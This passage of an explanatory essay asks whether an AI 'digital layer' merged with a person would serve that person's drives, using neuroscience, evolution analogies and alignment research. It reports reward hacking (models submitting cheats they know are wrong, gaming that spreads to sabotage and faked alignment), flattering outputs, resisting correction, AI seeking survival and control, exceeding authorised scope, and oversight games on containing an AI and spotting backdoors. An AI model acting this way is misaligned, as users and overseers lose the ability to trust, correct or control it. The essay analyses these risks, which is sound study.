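These drugs may affect more than appetite. Chen and Macosko note that GLP-1 acts on hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem, and on cells in learning areas such as the striatum and hippocampus. They describe the drugs as a recent clinical success against addiction, which somewhat overstates the evidence so far. In a 2025 study, for example, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on days when they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

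People also ask doctors to reduce their sexual desire. In a Swedish trial published in 2020, Valdemar Landgren, Christoffer Rahm and colleagues studied 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help because one of their own drives appalled or frightened them. Half of them received degarelix, which blocks the hormone that the hypothalamus uses to start testosterone production. Two weeks later, these men scored lower than the placebo group on a measure of the risk that they would abuse a child, largely because their sexual desire had fallen.

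Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain in two women with severe obesity, aged 45 and 56. Both often felt unable to stop eating and had regained weight after stomach surgery. For six months the researchers only recorded brain activity. Slow electrical rhythms in the nucleus accumbens grew stronger in the two seconds before a bite when the women lost control at a buffet of their favourite foods, but not before bites of an ordinary meal. At home the same rhythms were stronger during cravings than during plain hunger, though in one woman this was clear only on the left side.

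The researchers then programmed the implant to respond to these rhythms with a brief burst of stimulation. Because the rhythms also occur in sleep, it worked only between seven in the morning and ten at night. After six months the women reported 80 and 87 per cent fewer episodes of lost control, and they had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms. One of them no longer met the criteria for binge eating disorder. The study had only two patients and no comparison group, so the improvement could have had other causes, and Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the rhythms did not always signal a craving. Still, unlike Neuralink's implant, this one acted on a drive, at the patient's request and against what she would want a minute later.

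These patients wanted one drive to be weaker because it interfered with other things they cared about, but like the people Musk has met, they didn't want to delete their limbic system. Musk has made the same choice, and credited fasting and Wegovy with his weight loss in 2022.

These treatments complicate the idea of service by result. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, a meal moves the body closer to its set point, whereas an appetite drug works more as if it had moved the set point. A cook could likewise keep his employer from feeling hungry by making dinner or by putting an appetite suppressant in her tea. If she asked for the suppressant, he has done her a favour, but otherwise he has drugged her without her consent, and she stops complaining of hunger in both cases. Someone who judged a digital layer only by whether people's drives had subsided could not tell these cases apart.

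### Sex without procreation

Musk's example is more ambiguous than he seems to notice. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called sex "quite a silly action" when nobody intends to have a child, but the fact that people are so devoted to it is fairly good evidence that the cortex serves the sex drive. Developing the pill and the intrauterine device took a great deal of chemistry and engineering, and the United Nations estimates that 874 million women were using modern contraception in 2021.

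The sex drive is common because ancestors who had it left more descendants. Contraception lets people satisfy it without having children, and the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to just over two. This example shows that a clever system can serve a drive without doing what natural selection favoured the drive for.

Which half of the example matters for AI depends on whether people would take the place of the limbic system or of natural selection. Musk casts them as the limbic system, with a digital layer working to please them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares them to natural selection. In his version, people train an AI to care about them, but it ends up caring about something that merely coincided with their approval during training.

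### Does evolution tell us anything about AI?

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that creatures who cared purely about spreading their genes would not bother having sex with birth control, or eat sweets that harmed their chances of reproducing. People instead have many separate desires that used to lead to offspring. On the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *A lot of people want kids* adds that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors.

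Yudkowsky and Soares argue that parents love their children and not their genes, so the fact that many people want children doesn't show that humans still care about what evolution selected for. They imagine a treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality alone. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it. If an AI cared about kindness the way people care about genes, they argue, it would in time invent the equivalent of birth control for kindness.

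*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first, that humans regularly trade reproduction off against other things they value, is hard to deny. The second is that a future shaped by an AI that valued goodness only as much as humans value reproduction would not be very good. The second claim needs further argument because it is about AI.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of humans, which is success in evolutionary terms. The population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion now. But a large population today doesn't show that people will keep having enough children to maintain it. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the usual story that sex reliably led to offspring until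 contraception recently broke the link. History gives some support to this objection, since French couples were already having fewer children by the early nineteenth century, long before the pill.

*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) objects to the thought experiment about DNA. It argues that natural selection favours traits regardless of which molecule carries them, so parents whose DNA-free children inherited their traits would still be passing on their genes in the sense that matters. It also argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment, so evolution's failure to produce such adults tells us little. The essay accepts the weaker conclusion that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from what the process selects for.

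Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes the most detailed case against the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution sets up a brain's reward circuits and rules for learning, and the brain then learns for a lifetime without further correction from evolution. Pope assumes that a brain changes itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small adjustment at the end. Developers, by contrast, train the AI directly. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* emphasises that they can also choose what the AI learns from and what it is rewarded for.

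Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system going wrong in a new setting. A woman who uses the pill learned what she wants in a world that already had pharmacies, not on the savannah. In his terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently.

Pope argues that the example proves little by imagining a firm whose cars explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that if such a firm had come to dominate the market with the world's most functional cars, that would be worth knowing. Evolution, after all, produced the only general intelligence anyone had seen before AI.

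Pope's objection is a strong one against estimating the probability of a disaster from the history of contraception. But the worry behind the example remains, because developers can reward only the behavior they can observe, and an AI could learn to produce that behavior for its own reasons.

Pope and Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a better comparison lies within a single life, between a person's reward circuits and the values she learns from them. Musk's argument also depends on this comparison, and how people treat their drives is direct evidence about it. Most people go on eating, making friends and looking after their children, so their learned values mostly still serve their drives. But a woman on semaglutide learned to care about her health and looks from circuits like the ones that make her hungry, and she is acting on those values to weaken her hunger.

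## What would tie a digital layer to a person

The woman on semaglutide can use her cortex to weaken her hunger, but if she stopped eating altogether, her cortex would die along with her hypothalamus. Musk's argument assumes that whatever makes the cortex serve the drives would also make a digital layer serve a person. Several things tie the cortex to the drives, and an AI she could buy today has none of them by default.

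### Five ties, and what a company sells

| What joins the cortex to the drives | What a commercial AI has instead |
|---|---|
| The same genome builds both, and neither can reproduce without the other | A company designs it and decides which versions to keep |
| One blood supply keeps both alive | Data centres go on running after a user dies |
| They develop and learn together from before birth | It finishes most of its learning before it meets the user |
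| The drives send training signals that the cortex can't easily cut | The company chooses the training signals |
| Neither has a copy anywhere else | Many copies run at once for other customers |

Companies train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Then people compare its answers, and it learns to give the kind they prefer. It also practises on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a test. Nearly all of this training happens before a customer types her first question. The system may store notes about her, but her conversations don't usually change the connections in the model's network.

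A company can choose to train its model on customers' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought the ratings had probably contributed to the problem, so tying the model more closely to users' approval had apparently made it worse for them.

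The shared genome matters because a part that can spread by itself can keep doing so even if it harms the whole. In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice studied a virus that infects bacteria. When the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its daughter cells, strains that did little harm to their hosts took over. When it could also infect new bacteria, more harmful strains did better. Similarly, one cancer in dogs spreads during mating and has outlived the dog it began in by thousands of years.

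A digital layer is more like the infectious virus, since it can move on to new customers whatever happens to the old ones. Competition might partly make up for this, because a company has reason to drop a model that people dislike. But competition favours whatever keeps customers paying, which can include products that harm them, such as slot machines.

Engineers could imitate the shared body by running the layer on hardware that stopped when its user died. This would matter only if the AI tried to keep itself running. Such an AI would have a reason to keep her alive, but not necessarily to do what she wanted. It might prevent her from skydiving or going on a hunger strike.

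At present, a device can be separated from its user while both still work. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of approaching seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. After its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant, although she had tried to keep it.

Learning together starts early. Julie Mennella and colleagues reported in 2001 that babies whose mothers had drunk carrot juice late in pregnancy pulled fewer faces at carrot-flavoured cereal months later. So a person's brain begins to learn about food before she has seen any. A digital layer that arrived when she was thirty would have learned first from other people's writing, and only later about her.

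A digital layer might serve a person even without such a tie. A guide dog shares neither genes nor a body with its owner, and an organisation trains it before the two meet, yet it serves its owner well, even refusing an order to step in front of a car. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years, the dog depends on its owner for food, and both, as mammals, like company. If a digital layer turned out to be as reliable as a guide dog, the reason would have to be how its makers trained it, and the example of the cortex would have given no grounds to expect that reliability.

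### Training software from brain signals

Of the five ties, researchers have tried hardest to build the training signal. When people see a machine make a mistake, the voltage at their scalp changes briefly in a characteristic way. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this change, called an error-related potential. If software could use it as a reward, a machine might learn what someone wanted without instructions.

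Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, tried this with twelve volunteers. Each volunteer first watched about 350 moves by a cursor or a robot arm, a fifth of them in the wrong direction. Over 25 minutes on average, a program learned to distinguish the brain's responses to wrong and right moves. The machine then started again, with random moves at first, to reach a target that only the volunteer knew. After each move, the program's reading of the volunteer's EEG served as the machine's reward.

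The program judged 73 to 74 per cent of the moves correctly. In 100 moves, the machines reached about 12 targets on average, while random movement would have reached about 2.3. By the end, the cursor took about 1.2 times as many moves as necessary, and the arms about twice as many. The arms learned to reach targets that were not used in the calibration. The researchers also checked whether the program was simply detecting which way the machine had moved, perhaps from the volunteers' eye movements, but it could tell the direction no better than chance.

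Learning can succeed with such an unreliable signal because random errors average out. If each reading is right 74 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority of nine readings of the same move is right about 94 per cent of the time. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent error. If a move looked right to the volunteers but wasn't, it would produce no error signal however often they saw it, so the machine would learn it.

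The volunteers in that experiment watched for targets that the researchers had set. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), seven people directed a real robot with hand gestures of their choice. The robot started with no information about what any gesture meant. It tried an action after each gesture, and got a reward of 1 if the EEG showed no error signal and 0 if it did. The detector's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong actions, was 90 per cent, and the robot learned which action went with which gesture. In principle, the person could later change what a gesture meant and the robot would learn the new meaning.

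In these two experiments brain signals were the only reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined them with an ordinary reward for completing a task:

r(total) = r(task) + β(0.5 − p)

Here *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability that a person would see the latest action as a mistake, and *β* sets how much that estimate counts. If *β* is 0.3, the machine loses 0.12 when *p* is 0.9 and gains 0.12 when *p* is 0.1.

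The machine was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to move an object past obstacles. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time without brain signals, 37 per cent with *β* at 0.3, and 14 per cent with *β* at 0.5. The spread around each figure was larger than the differences between them, so the improvement may be partly luck. At 0.5 the arm also had the fewest collisions, and the researchers think it had become too cautious. The EEG came from existing recordings of twelve people, so nobody was watching the arm as it learned.

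Blood flow in the brain offers another signal. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured it in 25 people, using a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the video game Flappy Bird. The signal lagged five to seven seconds behind events. Programs that used it to tell good performance from bad scored 67 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 46 per cent when distinguishing good, mediocre and terrible performance. A program trained on other people's brain data improved considerably after further training on a little data from its intended user.

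Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it down in the right place. Adding the signal to the arm's reward made little or no difference. Training improved when the researchers used the signal to adjust the arm's estimates of how good each action was, but it improved less when they deliberately corrupted the signal.

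But the labels that taught the decoder what counted as a good action came from programs already skilled at the task, not from the people wearing the headbands. The researchers acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. If a participant had wanted the cube somewhere else, the decoder could not have detected it.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that used the brain's error signals in work with robots, all done in laboratories. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reports that fewer studies have used these signals to reduce a machine's future mistakes than to correct one it has just made. The more common use, correction, is closer to service by command than to service by training.

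For most people, a button would work better than either. An EEG reading that is 74 per cent accurate carries about a sixth of a bit when right and wrong moves are equally common, while a button press can carry nearly a whole bit. But brain signals are attractive because people produce them without trying, even when their hands are full or they can't move.

These experiments show that a person's brain can train a machine, but the machines learned to satisfy a passing intention. The volunteers cared whether the arm reached its target because a researcher had asked them to watch for it. An error signal appears within about half a second of a machine departing from what someone has in mind. A machine can't learn from that signal that the pension plan a person has just approved will leave her poor at seventy.

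### What an implant would have to read

Neuralink's implant records from the motor cortex, where activity varies with the direction and speed of the movement a person is trying to make. Iturrate and colleagues note that most interfaces of this kind decode these quantities. If a hungry man uses one to order a pizza, the computer receives the path of a cursor and a click. It would receive the same path and click if he were ordering for his daughter and wasn't hungry himself. An AI could guess whether he was hungry from the time of day and his past orders, but it could do that just as well if he used a mouse.

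Some information about motive does reach the motor cortex. In 2015 Brandi Marsh, Joseph Francis and colleagues reported that neurons in monkeys' motor cortex fired differently when a cue had signaled a reward. The difference indicates that a reward is coming, but not which need it would meet.

To read hunger itself, an implant would have to reach the hypothalamus, near the centre of the head. There, the AgRP neurons that promote eating lie beside cells that suppress it. Researchers can tell them apart in mice by altering the animals' genes, but an ordinary electrode records whichever cells are close to it. Stimulating the right cells is no easier. In 2008 Clement Hamani, Andres Lozano and colleagues described a very obese man whose hypothalamus they had stimulated to try to reduce his appetite. He suddenly had a vivid memory of being in a park with friends when he was about twenty, probably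 because the current had spread to a nearby bundle of fibres involved in memory.

Even a perfect recording would be easy to misread. AgRP neurons become less active when a hungry mouse sees food, before it has eaten any. If a digital layer were rewarded for reducing their activity, it could get some of that reward by showing its user a picture of food.

The striatum is more accessible, and surgeons have already put electrodes there, as in the trial for loss-of-control eating. Iturrate and colleagues also mention rodent research that used signals from the nucleus accumbens to help an interface adapt. Measuring dopamine in people is harder. Kenneth Kishida, Read Montague and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had done so in 17 patients who played an investment game during brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. Dopamine in the patients' striatum reflected both how their bets had turned out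 compared with what they expected and how other bets would have turned out.

Dopamine would be an odd reward for a digital layer in any case. Once the woman at the desk has learned to expect a good lunch, the dopamine burst comes when she sees that one is on the way, and eating it causes no further burst. If her bursts were the layer's reward, it would be rewarded for promising lunches but not for delivering them. It would lose some reward when a lunch failed to arrive, which would discourage constant false promises, but it would still be rewarded for finding new things to promise.

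A full merger would create a different problem, because the layer could stimulate the drives as well as read them. It could then change the signals that were training it. Suppose the layer were rewarded by Keramati and Gutkin's simplest rule, for closing the gap between a woman's stored energy, at 60, and her set point of 100. If she ate a meal worth 20, the layer would receive a reward of 20. If it could instead stimulate her hypothalamus to lower the set point to 60, it would receive 40 without her eating anything.

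The cortex mostly lacks the power to change a person's appetites directly, which may be a large part of why people keep using it to find food. Engineers could give a digital layer the same limit by letting it read from the brain while someone else, such as a doctor, controlled any stimulation. The layer could still influence its user's appetites through what it showed and told her, as advertisers do.

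### An AI with no aims of its own

A digital layer may need none of these ties if it has no aims that could conflict with a person's. People don't worry that a pacemaker will work against its owner, for example, even though it shares no genes with him and learns nothing from his drives.

Jeff Hawkins takes roughly this view of AI in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He thinks the neocortex has no goals by itself, so engineers who copied only that part of the brain would leave out people's drives. The result would be like a map, which can show the way to the harbour or the hospital but has no destination of its own. This would suit Musk's idea of people as a "source of will", because people would choose the destination.

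Byrnes, whose own theory owes a good deal to Hawkins, agrees with him that a cortex alone would do nothing dangerous. But Byrnes adds that it would do nothing useful either, so nobody intends to build only a cortex. To make the system useful, its builders have to add some source of goals, and whether the whole is safe depends on what they add. Hawkins accepts that intelligent machines will need some counterpart of the old brain, but Byrnes complains that Hawkins says little about how to design one.

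Curiosity may be necessary for a machine to become intelligent, but Byrnes doubts that sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness is. Nobody knows how the brain produces these social drives, and he expects most builders to put off finding out. Builders can also invent drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

He thinks the invented drives will be popular because they are easy to write and work well at first. A program rewarded whenever a bank balance rises may begin by finding good investments. As it becomes more capable, it may discover that borrowing money or breaking into the bank's computers raises the balance faster.

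The obvious alternative is a drive to do whatever one's supervisor wants. Byrnes lists this too, but says nobody knows how to implement it. Unlike a bank balance, what a supervisor wants is not a number that a program can look up. Builders therefore have to reward a substitute, such as her ratings or the error signals recorded from her scalp, and a machine can learn to produce the substitute without doing what she wants.

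Today's assistants complicate this argument because they follow most instructions, although nobody has written down a complete rule for what their users want. Much of that ability seems to come from learning to predict human writing, which is very different from how Byrnes thinks a brain gets its motives. This suggests that builders can make a lot of progress without a precise specification. But the flattering version of GPT-4o also followed instructions, and OpenAI had not intended the flattery.

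In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes building the part that Hawkins would leave out. An AI agent would have a separate drive that determines whether to continue, stop or switch to something else, while a language model would work out how to do it. (The id is Freud's name for the source of instinct.) The preprint tests only a very simple version of the drive, without the language model. Tiny programs each steered a simulated bacterium around a dish, and those that kept it near food lasted longer and left more copies.

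In the first test, selection produced a constant backward push, which happened to keep the bacterium near the food without using its senses, although steering by the senses would have worked best. This exploit was harmless, and Shkolnikov stopped it by changing the dish. But even a drive as simple as staying near food had produced behaviour that its designer had not planned.

### A part of the person, or someone else's agent

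Even a digital layer with suitable drives might not belong to its user as her cortex does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and calls anything that can set goals an entity. People and companies are entities, and an AI can be one if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

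An entity usually achieves its goals through smaller systems, and Chin and colleagues distinguish the ones it runs itself from the ones another entity runs. In their example, a delivery company that decides to reroute a parcel can change its own plans as it likes, but it can't simply change what its driver wants, because he has his own goals. It has to offer a bonus, set rules, or hire someone whose goals already fit the job.

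Musk thinks of the digital layer as a third part of one person, which would make it a system that the person runs herself. An AI that pursued goals well enough to be worth merging with would have more in common with a delivery driver. The company that trained it would be the employer, and the user would be closer to a customer waiting for a parcel. The user would also have little leverage over the AI. A driver works for a bonus because he wants money, but if the user cancelled her subscription, the company would lose some revenue while the AI might lose nothing that its training had led it to pursue.

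The brain doesn't fit the distinction neatly either. Chin and colleagues write that an entity is free to configure its own systems as it pleases. But people can't configure their own hunger that way, and much of the drives' hold on them depends on this. If users could rewrite a digital layer's goals whenever they liked, they would have more control over it than over any part of their brains, and the brain would be no guide to how the layer would behave.

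A company can also tolerate a good deal of independence in its driver. Chin and colleagues point out that if he wants to learn the guitar, the company need not care as long as he practises outside working hours. A digital layer that did most of a person's thinking would always be working, so any separate aims it had would be harder to ignore.

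## Whether a far more capable layer would stay subordinate

Even if engineers built the missing training signal, so that a woman's digital layer learned from an accurate record of how satisfied she was, Musk's argument would still need its last premise, that a larger gap in capability would not stop the layer from serving her. We can't test this premise by looking at the brain, because the human cortex is far more capable than the hypothalamus, but that gap changes little over an adult's life, whereas companies intend to keep improving their AI for as long as they can.

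A system can become more capable while pursuing the same goals, but its behavior may still change because it can do things it couldn't do before.

### One reward, two searchers

Suppose the layer is scored on its user's satisfaction. Honest help, such as finding her a better doctor, scores up to 10, while tampering with the score gives 100. The layer evaluates as many plans as it can and carries out the one it predicts will score highest.

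A weak version gets through a thousand plans. If only one plan in a million would tamper successfully, it almost certainly finds nothing but honest help, and it looks loyal. A stronger version has the same reward but gets through more plans. The chance that at least one of *n* plans would tamper is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a way to tamper |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
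| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.9% |

The goal is the same in every row, so a company that tested only the first version would learn almost nothing about the last.

Punishment helps for a while. Suppose the company sets the score to −500 whenever it catches the layer tampering, and it catches a share *q* of attempts. Tampering then scores 100(1 − *q*) − 500*q* on average, which beats the best honest help only if *q* is below 15 per cent. But *q* would probably fall as the layer became more capable and harder to catch.

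The example assumes a layer that picks whatever scores highest, but training by reward may not produce such a layer. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it, which is different from making a system want reward. A layer that had been rewarded only for honest help might come to pursue honest help. Similarly, most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding but don't want to take it.

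This is a good objection, but it depends on what happens during training. If the layer happens to try tampering while it is still learning, the high score it gets will make it more likely to tamper again.

### When the score and the task come apart

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, created this situation deliberately. They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them according to an incomplete set of tests. They used a complete set, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked. In the main experiment, the model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests reached 0.49 about 100 steps into training, then fell to 0.12. By the end, nearly 65 per cent of its programs were hacks, which passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

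Misunderstanding the task did not cause the model to cheat. Early in training, before cheating was common, the model became better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting what the flawed tests would accept, and then at reasoning about the difference. In one example, it at first treated a cheat as a solution in its written reasoning. A hundred steps later, it wrote that the same cheat did not solve the problem, but submitted it anyway.

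When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, the cheating subsided, but the model could still explain how to cheat when asked. It cheated again once they restored the flawed reward. A digital layer that behaved well under careful supervision might likewise keep the ability to misbehave and use it if supervision got worse.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that such cheating can spread to other misconduct. According to Thaman's summary of the study in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model that learned to game its reward in coding tasks went on, in some tests, to sabotage work and fake agreement with its trainers' aims. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that gaming these tasks was acceptable, it still gamed them, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Permission may have broken the association between gaming a task and misbehaving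 in general.

Thaman tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Depending on the model, the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent. Two of the models, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were built on the same base model. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the other in 0.6 per cent. The rest of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Thaman tested each model on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with a measured rate of zero could have a true rate of a few per cent.

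Some remedies work well. When Thaman closed the more obvious loopholes, exploits fell by 88 per cent and the models completed as many tasks as before. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted each training update to the directions typical of runs without cheating. This delayed the cheating and preserved more of the model's mathematical ability.

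### Do stronger models cheat more?

The toy example predicts that cheating should rise with capability, and several results point the other way. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself. The researchers kept back other tests that combined the features, and measured the gap:

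gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones had smaller gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that, among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less.

One weakness of Zhao and colleagues' measure is that a model that makes an honest attempt but writes poor code will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones, so part of the improvement may just be better programming. Even the strongest models had some gap, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably help and often made the worst cases worse.

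Task difficulty may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the models tested cheated more as tasks became harder, and that telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. In Thaman's tests, the models that cheated least also cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks. More tasks are easy for a stronger model, so it has less reason to cheat on any fixed set of them. But people will presumably give stronger models harder work.

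The incentive to tamper also depends on the size of the rewards. A program that passes every test honestly gets full marks, so cheating can't get it more. In the toy example, however, tampering brings ten times the reward of the best honest help, so getting better at honest help would never remove the incentive to tamper. Engineers might therefore do well to cap a digital layer's reward at a level that honest work can reach. A cap would not help when the honest work was harder than the tampering.

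*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in their training, instructions and tasks. That seems right. These experiments show that a more capable system can learn to game a reward while understanding what people wanted, but not that it usually will.

### Weak teachers with strong pupils

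A user of a far more capable layer would have trouble judging its work. She might approve a financial plan because she couldn't see its flaws. In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested a version of this problem, using a weak model in place of the person.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model to do a task. They then used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the weak teaching recovered:

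share recovered = (pupil − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, its pupil 75, and a pupil trained on correct answers 90, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, the share rose to nearly 80 per cent.

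The pupil could surpass its teacher because it already had much of the relevant knowledge and the teacher only had to draw it out. In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus has a similar role, since it can train the cortex to recognize a debt even though it can't recognize one itself. So the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that simple teachers can direct more capable learners.

However, the method worked poorly when the stronger model had to learn which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, the task most like learning a user's wishes. Burns and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including examples of human-level work, before it was trained on the weak model's answers. A superhuman system could not have been trained on examples of superhuman work in the same way. It might also be much better at predicting its supervisors' mistakes,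 and could learn to reproduce them instead of doing the task.

A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher and from what the training procedure optimizes. It advises against training the pupil for too long, because the pupil then learns the teacher's errors. A digital layer that kept learning from its user for decades would have plenty of time to learn the user's errors.

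### Guarding something cleverer

Nothing in those experiments gave the pupil a reason to mislead its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the hostile case, in which one model tries to get past another that guards against it. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating)/400))

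If an attacker is rated 400 points above a guard, the guard has a one in eleven chance of winning. Engels and colleagues estimated each model's general ability from a public leaderboard, then measured how that ability translated into skill at attacking or guarding in four games. They used the fitted trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the attacker's *general* rating were 400 points above the first guard's.

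| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

The last figure is barely better than the 50% of debates a judge would get right by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

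They already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model can check one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, and so on up to the system people are worried about. Since every check has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. If each of three checks works 80 per cent of the time, all three work only 51 per cent of the time. A chain can still be better than a single check, because the gap in capability at each step is smaller.

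In three of the games, general ability improved guarding more than attacking, so a society that kept its best guards nearly as capable as its best systems would be better placed than the table suggests. In Backdoor Code, general ability improved attacking more, but mainly because stronger models more often produced flawed programs that ran. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to spot.

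The games are crude because researchers told the attackers to attack, role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping, and the players were models from 2025 or earlier. The percentages are best read as a warning about relying on commands to make an AI serve its user. If the AI layer's aims conflict with its user's, her ability to stop it will probably decline as it gets cleverer, unless something equally clever is on her side. Engels and colleagues add that oversight has to keep succeeding. If each new generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that people were still in control would fall to 50 per cent after about 69 generations.

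Companies already find it hard to get AI models to respect limits on their authority. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doesn't expect people to win a contest for control with more intelligent AI. He told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI agents would soon acquire two further goals, staying alive and getting more control. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that he could think of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts.

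A baby cannot outwit its mother or check her work, and it doesn't need to. Hinton said in October 2026 that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because instinct pushes her to respond, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). If an AI had an equally deep concern for people, becoming cleverer would make it better at looking after them. In the toy example, it would see the plan that scores 100 but not want to carry it out.

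Hinton also compares AI that can rewrite itself to a mother who may long to sleep when her baby cries but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom argued more generally that an agent has reason to protect its present goals, because it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else. The same argument implies that a system whose goals are wrong from the start would have reason to resist correction.

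Maternal care is partly learned. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups at first, but many begin to care for them after several days with them, and people become devoted to children they adopt. This is compatible with Hinton's proposal, because learned care seems to build on innate circuits, some of them in the hypothalamus, and an AI could also learn to care from a suitable starting point. It also partly answers a complaint in TechCentral.ie that the metaphor is sexist and treats care as feminine, since fathers would serve Hinton's purpose equally well.

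The wrong object can also trigger an instinct, as when an oystercatcher tries to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. An AI with an instinct to respond to signs of human distress might prefer whatever showed those signs most strongly, even if it wasn't a person.

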